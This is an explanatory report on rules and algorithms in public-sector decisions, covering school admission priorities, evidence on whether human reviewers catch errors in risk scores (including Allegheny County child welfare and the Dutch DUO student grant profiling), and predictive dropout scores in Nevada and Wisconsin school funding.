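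Suppose a district divides €1 million among ten schools, and a persuasive head teacher wins an extra €50,000 for one of them. The other nine lose about €5,600 each, which is too little for any of them to investigate. Their heads may never find out, whereas A's parents at least know that A has lost a place. Favouritism is therefore easier to hide in a budget than in admissions, which strengthens the case for a published formula.

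Even so, governments that use formulas for nearly everything else tend to leave out capital spending, such as buildings, which is sensible because pupil numbers can't be used to predict which school's roof will fail. Money is also easier to divide than school places. A district can hold back 1% of the budget for emergencies at a small cost to every school, but it can't take 1% of a place from each pupil.

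### Stockholm's relative proximity rule

A rule can leave officials almost nothing to decide and still contain a choice that parents could reasonably dispute. The City of Stockholm's *Rules for decision on school placement* apply when a school has too few places. In the youngest class, children with a sibling at the school come first if they live within two kilometres. The city then ranks children by "relative proximity", which is the walking distance from a child's home to the nearest alternative school minus the walking distance to the school in question. The child with the highest result gets the place, and a random draw settles ties.

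In the earlier example, Anna and Ben competed for the last place at North School, with South School as the alternative. Anna lives 1 km from North School and 2 km from South School, so being refused would add 1 km to her walk. Ben lives 1.2 km from North School and 5 km from South School, so it would add 3.8 km to his. Ben gets the place because he would have much further to walk if refused, although Anna lives closer. Anna's parents could answer that the nearest child should come first, and a rule based on plain distance would be just as precise and just as public.

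The calculation also counts any alternative school that teaches the right grade, whether or not the parents applied to it. Anna could therefore lose her place at North because of South School, even if South turns out to be full. A family with several schools close by will get a low result at all of them.

Kessel and Olme (2018), in *School Choice Priority Structures and School Segregation*, estimated who gains from different admission rules in Botkyrka, a municipality in Stockholm county. They modelled what families want from the choices parents made from 2011 to 2014, then simulated admissions under three sets of priorities: plain distance, a lottery, and seats reserved for groups in proportion to their share of the year's new pupils. The groups were based on parents' education and foreign background.

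Reserved seats reduced segregation by foreign background by about four points on a common 100-point index, compared with either of the other rules. Compared with the distance rule, they added 40 metres to an average journey of 957 metres and lowered the share of children who got their first choice by less than one percentage point from 83%. Highly educated families with a Swedish background did best under the distance rule, while less educated Swedish families and highly educated families with a foreign background did better with reserved seats. Botkyrka had plenty of spare places, so the choice of rule would probably matter more where schools are fuller.

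These results support the objection that priorities are political. Deferred acceptance applies whatever priorities it is given, and envy is justified only according to those priorities. If they favour children who live near good schools, a child whose parents can't afford to live there has no justified envy, however unfair the result may seem. Che and colleagues cite an estimate that geography accounts for about two-thirds of the gap in England between richer and poorer families in the quality of the schools they choose.

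Supporters of fixed rules would say that if distance favours the rich, the council should change the priorities for everyone, because an official who makes exceptions for a few poorer families does nothing for the rest. Before voting on new priorities, a council can also rerun last year's applications under them to see who would gain, a check it can't run on officials' individual decisions. Strategy-proof procedures make such tests more reliable, because families have less reason to misstate which schools they want.

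Rules don't remove every advantage of being well informed, though. Che and colleagues report that families surveyed while applying to schools in Chile, which also uses deferred acceptance, overestimated their chances of admission and stopped looking for schools too early. Parents there don't have to plead with an official, but they still need to know which schools exist and how hard they are to get into.

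### Unusual needs

The other main objection is that rules miss cases their writers didn't foresee. Suppose student C uses a wheelchair and only school Y has a lift. A rule based on siblings and distance would still send C to school Z.

The usual reply is to publish criteria for hardship and apply them before the match. If a child who can attend only one school goes to the top of that school's list, the order at Y becomes C, A, B. Deferred acceptance then puts B at X, C at Y and A at Z, just as the official's override did. A is no better off, but A's parents now get a reason they can check, and every other child with the same need gets the same priority. Somebody still has to decide whether C meets the criteria, preferably without knowing which child will lose a place as a result.

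Published criteria work only for needs that someone has thought of. A short list will leave out some children with serious needs, while a long or vague one will again give an advantage to families who can easily get a doctor's letter. It may therefore still be worth giving officials a limited power to make exceptions, provided they record each one and use it to consider whether the criteria need changing.

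Reserved seats are better suited to needs that many children share. *Preference Estimation in Deferred Acceptance with Partial School Rankings* (2020) explains that Chile introduced central admissions through its Inclusion Law of 2015 in response to concern about segregation. Chile's system reserves seats for several overlapping groups. *Overlapping Reserves without a Common Priority* (2026) examines how the order in which schools fill these seats affects who gets in.

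The order in which a school fills reserved and open seats can have a large effect, even with one group. Suppose a school has ten seats, three of them reserved for low-income pupils, and five low-income applicants ranked 2, 5, 8, 12 and 14 in the priority order. If the school fills the reserved seats first, they go to pupils 2, 5 and 8, and the seven open seats go to the highest-ranked of the other applicants, so three low-income pupils get in. If it fills the open seats first, pupils 2 and 5 get open seats and pupils 8, 12 and 14 get the reserved ones, so all five get in. Both versions reserve three seats, so a council that debates only that number overlooks the effect of the order.

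A procedure can also make exceptions that leave nobody worse off. Suppose student D prefers school Y to school X, students E and F prefer X to Y, and all three rank school Z last. X ranks the students D, F, E, and Y ranks them E, D, F. Deferred acceptance places D at X, E at Y and F at Z. D and E would both prefer to swap. The swap would place E at X even though F has higher priority there, but F would be at Z with or without it.

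Ortega and Arribillaga (2026), in *Justifiable Priority Violations*, argue that F has no good complaint about the swap. They would allow a departure from a pupil's priority if that pupil also gains, or if no change to the original result could have helped that pupil without harming someone else. The official's decision to move C fails this test because it makes A worse off. They applied their procedure to 64,893 applicants in Chile's 2025 admissions and found that it would have given 761 of them, or 1.2%, a school they preferred without moving anyone to a less preferred one. They left out the reserved seats and assumed that families listed their true preferences, although a family can sometimes gain under this procedure by misreporting them.

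Better rules cannot fully make up for a shortage of good schools. Abdulkadiroglu, Pathak and Walters found in *Who Gets What in Education* (2026) that even sophisticated ways of reassigning pupils among New York's existing high schools would bring only modest educational gains.

Extra capacity is the only remedy that helps C without taking anything from A. With a second seat at Y, deferred acceptance places both A and C there. English appeal panels can do something similar by ordering a school to take one more pupil. But a larger class may need another teacher or a bigger room, and a district that holds seats back for hardship cases has to refuse other children in the meantime. Those seats can also become a hidden reserve like those New York's schools once kept, unless the district publishes how many there are, who qualifies, and when it will release unclaimed seats.

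## Whether human reviewers catch the algorithm's mistakes

The arguments for human involvement and for fixed rules differ on whether officials can tell when an algorithm is wrong. If they can, letting them override it spares some pupils from its mistakes, but otherwise their overrides add new ones. Researchers have tested whether people can recognise these mistakes in experiments and in working agencies, though mostly outside schools.

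### Green's case against human oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that call for a person to oversee public-sector algorithms. Green defines oversight as a person's judgement at the moment the software produces its output. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 emphasise officials' discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people can't reliably do what any of these policies require.

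Banning purely automated decisions has little effect because a person already makes the final decision in most of the disputed cases. Human discretion does change results, but often for the worse. London police using live facial recognition believed its matches about three times as often as they should have. Telling officials to trust software less would have helped there, but it would not have helped with judges in several American jurisdictions, who regularly overrode risk-score recommendations to release defendants before trial and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

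Under policies that call for meaningful human involvement, reviewers are usually expected to understand the software and weigh all the evidence. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust a recommendation more even when it was wrong, and another in which seeing how a model worked made people worse at spotting its errors. Automation bias also persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the output.

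An agency usually buys predictive software because it forecasts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to check the forecasts. This makes mistakes harder to catch, because a teacher who can't predict which pupils will drop out will also struggle to tell which of the software's 500 predictions are wrong.

Green also objects that a promise of oversight makes a doubtful tool look safe. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, then called it a mere "second opinion" when critics pointed out its limits. In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consider a risk score in sentencing if they used their own discretion, and it upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it anyway. Green replies that a score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that the court's reassurance no longer holds if the score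 does change sentences.

The Dutch data protection authority has since given human review a similar role. In October 2024 it advised that the tax, benefits and customs services may use automated risk selection without a specific legal basis, provided that consequences follow only after meaningful human intervention and certain other conditions are met, according to a paper of the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of the Dutch parliament. Without that basis, the software's legality depends partly on how well people oversee it, and Green thinks people oversee algorithms badly.

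Green would require agencies to justify a tool before using it. An agency would have to publish its reasons for thinking the software suits the decision, along with evidence that the planned oversight works and that staff decide better with the tool than without it. The public would then review the case, and the agency could not start using the tool without democratic approval. For example, a school district that planned to have head teachers check a dropout score would need to show results from head teachers who had tried this, rather than just promise that they would check it.

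This is a reasonable demand, but much of Green's evidence concerns forecasts, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. Reviewers can improve on these only if they predict more accurately than the software in the cases where they disagree with it. Noticing a data-entry error, such as a clerk typing 6 instead of 16, requires no forecasting.

### Deference and stereotypes in experiments

Automation bias covers two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the software raised no alert, as when a tutor ignores a struggling pupil with a low risk score. In a commission error, a person follows bad advice despite evidence against it. Early studies often used pilots in automated cockpits. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews this older work and reports that people rely on software more when tasks are complex or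 time is short, and less when they expect to answer to others for their decisions.

Some people have the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, which means they stop using software after seeing it make a mistake, even when it is still more accurate than they are. Researchers have found this among people predicting how business school applicants would perform. Either a low or a high override rate can therefore be a sign of bad review.

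Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested whether people defer to software in particular or to any advice that suits their prejudices, a tendency they called selective adherence. In three experiments in the Netherlands, participants made a personnel decision about teachers after receiving a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that gave reason to doubt the prediction.

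| Experiment | Participants | Followed the algorithm more than the expert? | Followed advice more when it fitted a stereotype? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 | No | Not tested |
| 2 | 904 | No | Yes, from either source |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

The third experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, many of them from migrant families. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect may fade as people forget the scandal. The results also don't show that participants examined the algorithm's advice carefully, since they could have deferred too much to both the algorithm and the expert.

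Selective adherence can make review unfair even when it reduces mistakes. Suppose software wrongly denies tutoring to 20 pupils from migrant families and 20 other pupils. A reviewer who finds the refusals of pupils from migrant families easier to believe corrects five of those refusals and 15 of the others. The number of mistakes falls from 40 to 20, but 15 of the remaining 20 affect pupils from migrant families. Evaluators who counted only the total number of mistakes would judge the review a success.

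In a larger experiment from 2025 for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul and colleagues asked 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with advice from an algorithm. The participants followed a discriminatory algorithm as readily as a fair one, and their oversight did not prevent its discrimination. With the fair algorithm, their choices showed less gender bias, though their own prejudices still had some effect. The study did not include head teachers, and some participants said in interviews that they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. But a head teacher deciding on one pupil at a time would find discrimination just as hard to recognise.

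People may also correct mistakes in one direction only. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of Maryland courts in which human errors had led to incorrect sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to follow mistakenly low ones for violent offences. In schools, a reviewer might similarly question a refusal of support but accept a place that a pupil got by mistake.

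### Child welfare screeners and a faulty score

The best evidence that reviewers can catch mistakes comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a score from 1 to 20, based on administrative records, for how likely a child was to be taken into care or reported again. If the score for being taken into care reached 18, a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

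A software fault made some database queries return zero when the records contained something else, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions up to December 2017. Their data covered 11,802 reports, excluding those the law required the county to investigate.

The workers did take the tool into account. They still investigated about 45% of reports, but they chose different ones. Of the reports that the recalculated scores placed in the top category, they investigated 58% before the tool was introduced and 71% afterwards.

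The workers also departed from the score more often when it was wrong. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with around 30% of the others. They investigated reports that belonged in the top category about as often when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low as when it was correct.

Workers were less good at overriding scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports the software displayed in the top category, and 57% of those it had put there by mistake. The supervisor rule may have contributed, because it made high scores more trouble to override than low ones.

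Later events suggest that the workers' doubts were often justified. In the 11-to-15 band, social workers who visited the families decided that more than half of those with an understated score needed services, compared with 15% of the rest. Although this is another person's judgement rather than proof of harm to a child, and exists only for families the county investigated, it is a better check than the original score.

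The workers could catch the software's mistakes because they had the phone call and the county's own records in front of them. Suppose the software wrongly shows no earlier investigations of a family and displays a score of 9. The worker opens the file, finds three earlier investigations and sends someone to visit. She doesn't need to understand the model or be better at forecasting, because she has the correct history. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that the workers had learned to read these records before the tool existed. New staff who have always had a score may not develop the same skill.

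The tool showed workers only a score, not the inputs behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that seeing the inputs might have helped workers discover the fault, but might also have led them to trust the display and stop opening the records. Workers corrected many individual cases, but the fault kept producing wrong scores for others.

Most of the errors were small, and they weren't randomly assigned, so reports with wrong scores may have differed from the rest in other ways. Green mentions the study as an exception to the general pattern. This exception is important for schools, where unrecorded absences and wrong marks are common, but the study doesn't show that reviewers can improve a forecast made from correct data.

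### The Dutch student grant checks

DUO, the Dutch agency that handles schools' funding objections, also pays student grants. Students who live away from their parents get about €200 more a month, according to DutchNews.nl (2024), and some students register at an address where they don't live. From 2012 to 2023, DUO used a risk profile to help choose which students to investigate.

The profile scored students from 0 to 180 on three factors, giving more points to vocational students, younger students and those registered near their parents' address. A score of 60 or more meant high or very high risk. According to Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024), the designers relied on experience and "common sense". A change in the law had reduced the proof DUO needed to find misuse, and allowed it to make unannounced home visits and impose fines.

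A DUO employee selected the students to visit, following work instructions and going through each region's list in order of the profile's score. Staff left out student houses and care homes. They looked for students registered with relatives, homes that were small for the number of residents, and addresses close to the parents. DutchNews.nl points out that a student who lives with a brother or an aunt is legally entitled to the higher grant. External inspectors then visited the address, DUO decided whether there had been misuse, and the student could object.

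The staff therefore had much of what advocates of human review ask for, since they could drop anyone from the list and had information that the profile lacked. They also used their discretion heavily. In 2014 they selected only 2,400 of the 42,800 students whom the profile rated as high risk, although they lacked the capacity to visit most of these students anyway.

In 2023 journalists reported that, of 376 students whom lawyers had defended against accusations of misuse, 367 had a migration background. The education minister stopped use of the profile that June and hired the accountancy firm PwC to investigate. DUO commissioned Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit.

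PwC, which had migration figures only by postcode, concluded that the process had led to indirect discrimination, meaning that an apparently neutral practice put one group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. It also found that people knew in 2010 that DUO staff mainly picked vocational students with surnames that didn't sound Dutch, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*. A few years later DUO noticed signs of bias in the external inspectors' reports but apparently did nothing. The minister and the head of DUO apologised on 1 March 2024.

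In May, CBS supplied better data on the origins of more than 300,000 grant recipients. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) follows students who received the grant in February 2014 through each stage. Students count as having a non-European background if they or at least one parent was born outside Europe.

| Stage | Students | Share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|
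| Received the higher grant | 248,650 | 22.0% |
| Profile rated them high risk | 42,800 | 36.0% |
| Staff selected them for a check | 2,810 | 63.2% |
| DUO found misuse | 1,240 | 86.3% |

Students with a non-European background were 2.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a high-risk rating, and 6.2 times as likely to be selected by staff. The gap also existed among students with the same rating. Staff selected about 11.5% of high-risk students with a non-European background and 2.3% of all other high-risk students. In 2019 the share of students with a non-European background again rose, from 37.7% at the rating stage to 69.1% at selection.

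Some of this increase may still come from the profile, because the high-risk group includes every score from 60 to 180 and staff started at the top of the list, where the share of students with a non-European background may have been above 36%. But staff also selected 640 students whom the profile had rated as low risk. Among low-risk students, those with a non-European background were 1.8 times as likely to be picked as those of Dutch origin.

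The work instructions probably explain much of the rest. Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), the first of its two reports, compares risk scores with visits. Students registered in the same postcode as their parents had scores 3.7 times the average but were selected for visits at 8.3 times the average rate. The profile had already given them points for living close to their parents, and staff were then instructed to look for the same thing. Students with a non-European background more often lived near their parents, so both steps made them more likely to be selected.

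Algorithm Audit found no evidence that individual officials' prejudice caused the bias, but it did not investigate how the bias in the manual selection arose. Prejudice may still have played a part, and PwC's discovery about surnames makes that hard to rule out. In answers to parliamentary questions published by the Tweede Kamer, the minister accepted that the manual selection had strengthened the bias.

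If DUO's findings of misuse were reliable, its staff could argue that they had picked the right students, and had even been too suspicious of those without a non-European background. DUO found misuse in more than a third of the cases its process selected, while random checks of 387 students in 2014 and 293 in 2017 found it in under 4%. The 2014 counts also imply that DUO found misuse by about 60% of the selected students with a non-European background and 17% of the others.

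The findings came from the same process, though. DUO needed less proof than before, and its inspectors may have judged families differently. Erasmus Magazine's *DUO receives multiple warnings about ethnic profiling* describes a complaint from a student with a Turkish background, who said inspectors had told his aunt they often saw fraud among people with her background. The minister thought the distortion seemed to extend to the home visits. Only the random checks could have measured misuse independently, and they found about 14 cases in 2014, too few to compare groups.

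Even perfectly accurate findings would not have spared students who had followed the rules from a home visit. Students with a non-European background were 3.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to have a visit that found nothing wrong.

Objections didn't expose the pattern either. Between 79% and 85% of the students who objected in the years studied had a non-European background, and DUO upheld objections equally often whatever the student's origin. An official could handle each objection fairly without learning how DUO had chosen which students to visit.

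Although letters to parliament and court rulings had mentioned the criteria since 2012, Algorithm Audit found no sign that politicians, lawyers or journalists had warned DUO about possible bias in them. Amnesty International disagrees, and says that DUO failed to properly investigate concerns from lawyers and its own employees. In 2019, after the childcare benefits scandal, DUO checked whether the profile used ethnicity directly. The profile did not, and DUO seems to have looked no further.

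In October 2024 a court ruled that DUO had obtained its evidence against one student unlawfully because the selection was discriminatory, according to the Dutch Ministry of Education's *Vervolgstappen controle uitwonendenbeurs*. The following month the government decided to cancel all fines and repayments from the risk-based checks since 2012, which it expected to benefit about 10,000 students. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) puts the compensation plan at €61 million. The cancellation applies even to students who had misused the grant, because DUO had based its decisions on unlawfully obtained information. DUO began the repayments in September 2025, and in April 2026 the ministry acknowledged in *Studiefinanciering* that students may have suffered other harm too.

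### When review is likely to help

Reviewers in Pennsylvania and the Netherlands both had extra information and could override the score, but with opposite results. In Pennsylvania, the call workers' records contradicted the score where it was wrong. In the Netherlands, the DUO staff's instructions repeated the assumption behind the score, that a student living near their parents or with relatives is suspicious, so a second look made staff more confident without testing whether the score was right. Algorithm Audit therefore recommends that DUO not use the same criterion at different stages.

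If a dropout score relies on attendance, a school's reviewer will learn more from a recent conversation with the pupil, or from a doctor's letter explaining the absences, than from checking the attendance figures again.

The order in which reviewers see information may also matter. Green reports that people sometimes use algorithmic advice better if they have to make a preliminary decision before seeing it. This would suit schools, because a teacher could list the pupils who need help before opening the software's list, so the two lists would be independent. But this takes longer, and the lists will differ on many pupils, so the school still needs a way to settle the differences.

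Finding discrimination across a population still requires a system audit, and auditors have to compare groups after the human stage as well as after the software. An audit of DUO's profile alone would have found a ratio of 2.0 and missed the ratio of 6.2 after the human stage. DUO could have audited both stages early on, since CBS held the data on origin.

An agency without such data can still look for warning signs. Holstege and colleagues used a method that finds groups of students whom a system treats unusually harshly, without needing data on their origins. It split the 2014 recipients into three groups, in which the profile had rated 3%, 19% and 50% of students as high risk. The researchers then used aggregate figures on origin to estimate that 10%, 17% and 41% of students in the respective groups had a non-European background. The method can't prove discrimination, but it would have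 shown DUO which groups to investigate. An agency could run the same search on its employees' selections.

### A field trial for schools

De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that it would be unethical to give child welfare workers wrong scores on purpose. A school system could avoid this problem by randomising how staff review the scores, without changing the scores themselves.

Suppose a group of districts uses a dropout score to help decide which pupils to offer tutoring. The districts recruit 104 staff and give each person 200 randomly chosen files to review, at ten minutes per file, or about 33 hours of work each. A randomly chosen half of the staff see the score first. The other half read the pupil's current records and write down a decision and a reason before seeing the score. Both groups can change the result.

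Before announcing any places, the districts correct their attendance and marks data and rerun the software. The researchers look for errors that had left a pupil on the wrong side of the threshold, and count how many of them each group of staff had already put right. The districts keep some places in reserve so that no pupil loses tutoring because of an error the trial finds.

If 2% of files contain such an error, each group of staff will see about 208 errors. That gives the trial roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 45% in the share of errors corrected, allowing for some differences between reviewers. The researchers would also compare the share of each group of pupils on the software's list with its share on the staff's final list, as Algorithm Audit did for DUO. To test whether staff notice systematic faults, they could add invented files to each pile, give every invented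 pupil who has changed schools too low a score, and see whether anyone reports the pattern.

Staff will also overturn scores that were calculated correctly, and these decisions are harder to assess. Sometimes staff will know something important, such as a death in the family, and sometimes they will be wrong. Where the staff's selections differ from the software's, the districts could offer the disputed places by lottery and follow all these pupils for two or three years. If tutoring helps the pupils selected only by staff more than those selected only by the software, the staff's judgement was worth having. This comparison would need more pupils and take longer than counting corrected errors.

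The districts should decide in advance what would count as success, because small override rates can have large effects. Of the 10,400 files in one group, 208 have a consequential error. If staff correct 45% of those errors, 94 pupils get the right result. If they also overturn 1% of the other 10,192 scores without good reason, they create 102 new mistakes.

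## Whether a predicted risk score should decide school funding

Even if reviewers corrected every data error in a risk score, a school system would still have to decide whether to distribute money based on a prediction. Nevada was the first American state to put a machine-learning score into its school funding formula, and it has paid schools by that score since July 2023. Supporters think a prediction directs scarce money more precisely than a count of poor pupils. Opponents think prediction is the wrong basis for funding decisions, and if they are right, checking the predictions more carefully doesn't help.

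### Nevada's GRAD score

Nevada's legislature created the Pupil-Centered Funding Plan in 2019. The plan provides a base amount for every pupil and more for English learners, gifted pupils and "at-risk" pupils. Under the original law, pupils were at risk if they qualified for free or reduced-price school lunches or met another criterion that the State Board of Education chose. A 2023 law narrowed the group to a fifth of pupils, and the Nevada Revised Statutes (*NRS 387.1211*) now define an at-risk pupil as one "within the quintile of pupils determined to be most in need" of extra help to graduate. The Board prescribes how to measure need, and the state uses the GRAD (Graduation Related Analytic Data) score.

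Infinite Campus, the company whose software holds Nevada's pupil records, calculates the score. Tanner, Krausen and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator*, a report by the research organisation WestEd for the state's Commission on School Funding. The algorithm uses about 70 facts about a pupil, covering grades, attendance, behaviour, home and economic stability, to predict how likely the pupil is to graduate on time. It bases the prediction on what happened to earlier pupils with similar records. Around 1 October each year, the education department counts the pupils in each district whose scores are in the lowest fifth statewide. Those counts determine the following year's funding.

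A district receives an extra 0.35 of the base amount for each at-risk pupil. In fiscal year 2025 the base was $9,414, so the extra was $3,294. A pupil in several groups brings in only the highest weight, and special education has its own funding. A low-scoring pupil who is also learning English therefore brings in the English learner weight of 0.45, not the at-risk weight. In 2023–24, 97,395 pupils had scores in the lowest fifth, but only 63,049 brought in at-risk money, according to payment figures from the Nevada Department of Education.

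The new definition greatly reduced the number of eligible pupils, but the state also raised the amount for each one. The Nevada Independent reports that more than 240,000 pupils counted as at risk under the lunch rule. According to the department, $66.9 million went to 271,618 pupils before the change, or about $246 each. In the first year of the GRAD score, $197.8 million went to 63,049 pupils, or about $3,138 each. Critics who call the score a device for serving fewer pupils are right that the number fell, by about three-quarters, but Nevada's total at-risk spending nearly tripled.

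### Why supporters prefer a prediction

Lunch eligibility has become too broad to identify the pupils who most need help. In 2023/24, 82% of Nevada's pupils qualified, while a narrower poverty measure, direct certification, covered 42%. Direct certification automatically qualifies children for free lunches because their families receive certain public assistance.

Tanner and colleagues argue that a score linked to graduation will target that outcome better than any single category. Most formulas pay for every child in a category, such as every child in foster care. The GRAD score flagged 54% of Nevada's foster children, so the state can concentrate on those who also have other difficulties. Test results give the score some support, since 60% of at-risk pupils were at the lowest of four levels in English, compared with 26% of other pupils. In mathematics the figures were 70% and 32%.

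A wider definition either costs more or gives each pupil less. The table shows simple calculations based on the 2024–25 budget of about $200 million.

| Who counts as at risk | Pupils | Amount each for $200 million | Total cost at $3,294 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth of GRAD scores, after exclusions | 60,727 | $3,294 | $200 million |
| Direct certification, low estimate | 90,000 | $2,223 | $296 million |
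| Direct certification, high estimate | 150,000 | $1,334 | $494 million |
| The earlier lunch-based count | 271,618 | $737 | $895 million |

The low estimate comes from Educate Nevada Now, a group that campaigns on school funding and wants the state to use direct certification. The high estimate comes from WestEd. Both leave out English learners and pupils in special education, yet they differ by 60,000 pupils, so the legislature would need a better count to know what the change would cost.

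In *Hope for Systemic Support for At-Risk Students Reduced to Triage*, Educate Nevada Now argues that direct certification overlaps closely with the current at-risk group and adds other pupils in need. This is mostly right, since 74% of at-risk pupils are directly certified. But schools would stop receiving at-risk funding for the other 26%. Some of these pupils may be failing at school but come from families that earn slightly too much for public assistance or never applied for it.

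### Why opponents object to prediction itself

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Angelina Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan make a general case against "predictive optimization", which they define as using machine learning to predict a person's future and then basing a decision about that person on the prediction. They examined eight consequential examples and concluded that the same objections applied to all of them and that redesigning the software would not easily resolve them. They argue that developers should have to show that such a system is not harmful before anyone uses it.

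One objection to using risk scores this way is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. Suppose a school can pay for intensive tutoring for either Kim or Luis. Kim has an 80% risk of not graduating, mainly because of a long illness, and tutoring would lower it to 75%. Luis has a 50% risk because he is failing algebra, and tutoring would lower it to 25%. A school that ranks by risk helps Kim, although tutoring would reduce Luis's risk by five times as many percentage points. Both scores are correct, so a reviewer who checked them against the records would approve the wrong choice.

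Whether this is the wrong choice depends on the purpose of the money. A state that wants as many graduates as possible should help Luis, but one that believes it owes most to the pupils in the worst position may prefer Kim, even if the help works less often. Nevada's law refers to pupils "most in need" of help to graduate, which could describe either pupil.

Another objection is that a system may predict something other than what people care about. On-time graduation is easy to record, but a pupil can graduate on time without having learned much, and a school may have good reasons to help a child who would graduate anyway. For an eight-year-old, the GRAD score also forecasts an event about ten years away. Roughly two-thirds of the pupils at the lowest level in English are not at risk under Nevada's definition. At-risk pupils are a fifth of all pupils, and 60% of them are at that level. They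 therefore account for about 12% of all pupils, while 34% of all pupils are at that level.

*Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) argues that dropout prediction reproduces structural injustice however accurate it is, because it continues a long, racialised history of stigmatising the "dropout". Nevada classed 46% of Black pupils as at risk, compared with 23% of Hispanic pupils, 9% of white pupils and 4% of Asian pupils. It also classed 24% of boys and 17% of girls as at risk.

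These gaps matter differently from those in the Dutch student grant checks, where a high score could lead to a home visit from an inspector. In Nevada, a high-risk label brings in money, so labelling a smaller share of Black pupils high-risk would have sent less to their schools. Stigma is hardest to avoid in districts that spend the money on the at-risk pupils themselves, because staff have to know who those pupils are.

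Opponents of the score also have to say what should replace it. A poverty count rests on a cruder prediction, that poor children will on average need more help. Knowing which family receives food aid would give Kim's and Luis's school no better guidance. But anyone can understand a poverty count, and it doesn't involve predicting a particular child's future. A legislature can also defend it as compensation for hardship, whether or not the hardship later leads a child to drop out.

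### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin provides the longest record of what such predictions achieve. From 2012 to 2023, its education department gave schools a dropout risk score for every pupil in grades six to nine, based on more than 40 facts about each, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). *Identifying At-Risk K-12 Students in Multimodal Online Environments* (2020) explains that the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), which produced the scores, averaged the predictions of some of the best models from a large set of candidates. Schools received no extra money for pupils with high scores. The department didn't prescribe how schools should act on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what they did.

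Perdomo, Britton, Hardt and Abebe evaluated the system in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), using nearly a decade of data. They found that it ranked pupils accurately by their risk of dropping out. To estimate whether the warnings helped, they compared pupils whose scores were just above or below the line between two risk categories. These pupils have almost the same predicted risk, so a difference in graduation rates probably comes from the warning. The higher-risk label may have raised graduation by a single-digit percentage, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

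A ranking can be accurate even when most of its warnings are wrong. Feathers (2023) reported in The Markup that nearly three-quarters of the pupils who DEWS predicted would not graduate on time did graduate on time. If 100 of 1,000 pupils will drop out, and the software flags 200 pupils, including 50 of those 100, then three-quarters of the flags are false alarms. But 25% of flagged pupils drop out, about four times the 6% rate among the rest, so the ranking is still useful. Feathers also reported that the false alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black pupils than for white pupils. A false alarm could lead a Wisconsin teacher to expect less of a pupil, and it brought the school no benefit.

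Warnings can help when schools act on them. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* cites a 2017 experiment in which early warning systems reduced chronic absence and course failure. Wisconsin's weak result may therefore reflect what schools did with the scores. Without records of the help pupils received, nobody can tell whether schools ignored the warnings or tried things that didn't work.

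Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether schools needed individual scores. They designed a simple alternative that used only information about pupils' surroundings, such as their schools and districts, and concluded that it could target help just as efficiently. They argue that this is because dropping out in Wisconsin depends heavily on inequality between places, and that their conclusion would hold even if the individual predictions were highly accurate and schools had effective help to offer.

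### When individual scores add something

Predicting which pupils will drop out helps less when dropout risk differs more between schools, as two hypothetical pairs of schools show. Every school has 100 pupils, and the state can pay to help 100 pupils in each pair. In the first pair, 50 pupils at Hill School and five at Lake School will drop out without help. The state can reach 50 of these 55 by helping everyone at Hill, without knowing anything about individual pupils. Perfect predictions would let it reach only five more. In the second pair, 30 pupils at one school and 25 at the other will drop out without help. Helping everyone at one school would reach at most 30 of the 55, and perfect predictions would let the state reach 25 more.

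Shirali, Abebe and Hardt reached a similar result with a mathematical model in *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low* (2024). In their model, allocating resources by individual predictions works better than allocating them by averages for whole schools, hospitals or neighbourhoods only when those units differ little from one another and the budget is large.

Nevada seems less divided than Wisconsin by this measure. The state rates its schools from one to five stars, and in 2023/24 one-star schools had 23% of all pupils and 39% of those the GRAD score flags as at risk. Funding every pupil in those schools would have covered slightly more pupils than the score does but missed 61% of those it flags. But this comparison favours the score because it assumes the score flags the right pupils. A fair test would count how many of the pupils who later failed to graduate each method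 covered.

Some evidence suggests that help for whole schools works in Nevada, where one-star schools get a package of extra support. Tanner and colleagues compared schools that had just fallen into the one-star group with schools that had just escaped it. In Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, the one-star rating and the support that followed raised mathematics scores by 0.33 standard deviations. According to the Nevada Commission on School Funding's *Meeting Minutes Summary* (2025), this is about as much as intensive tutoring achieves.

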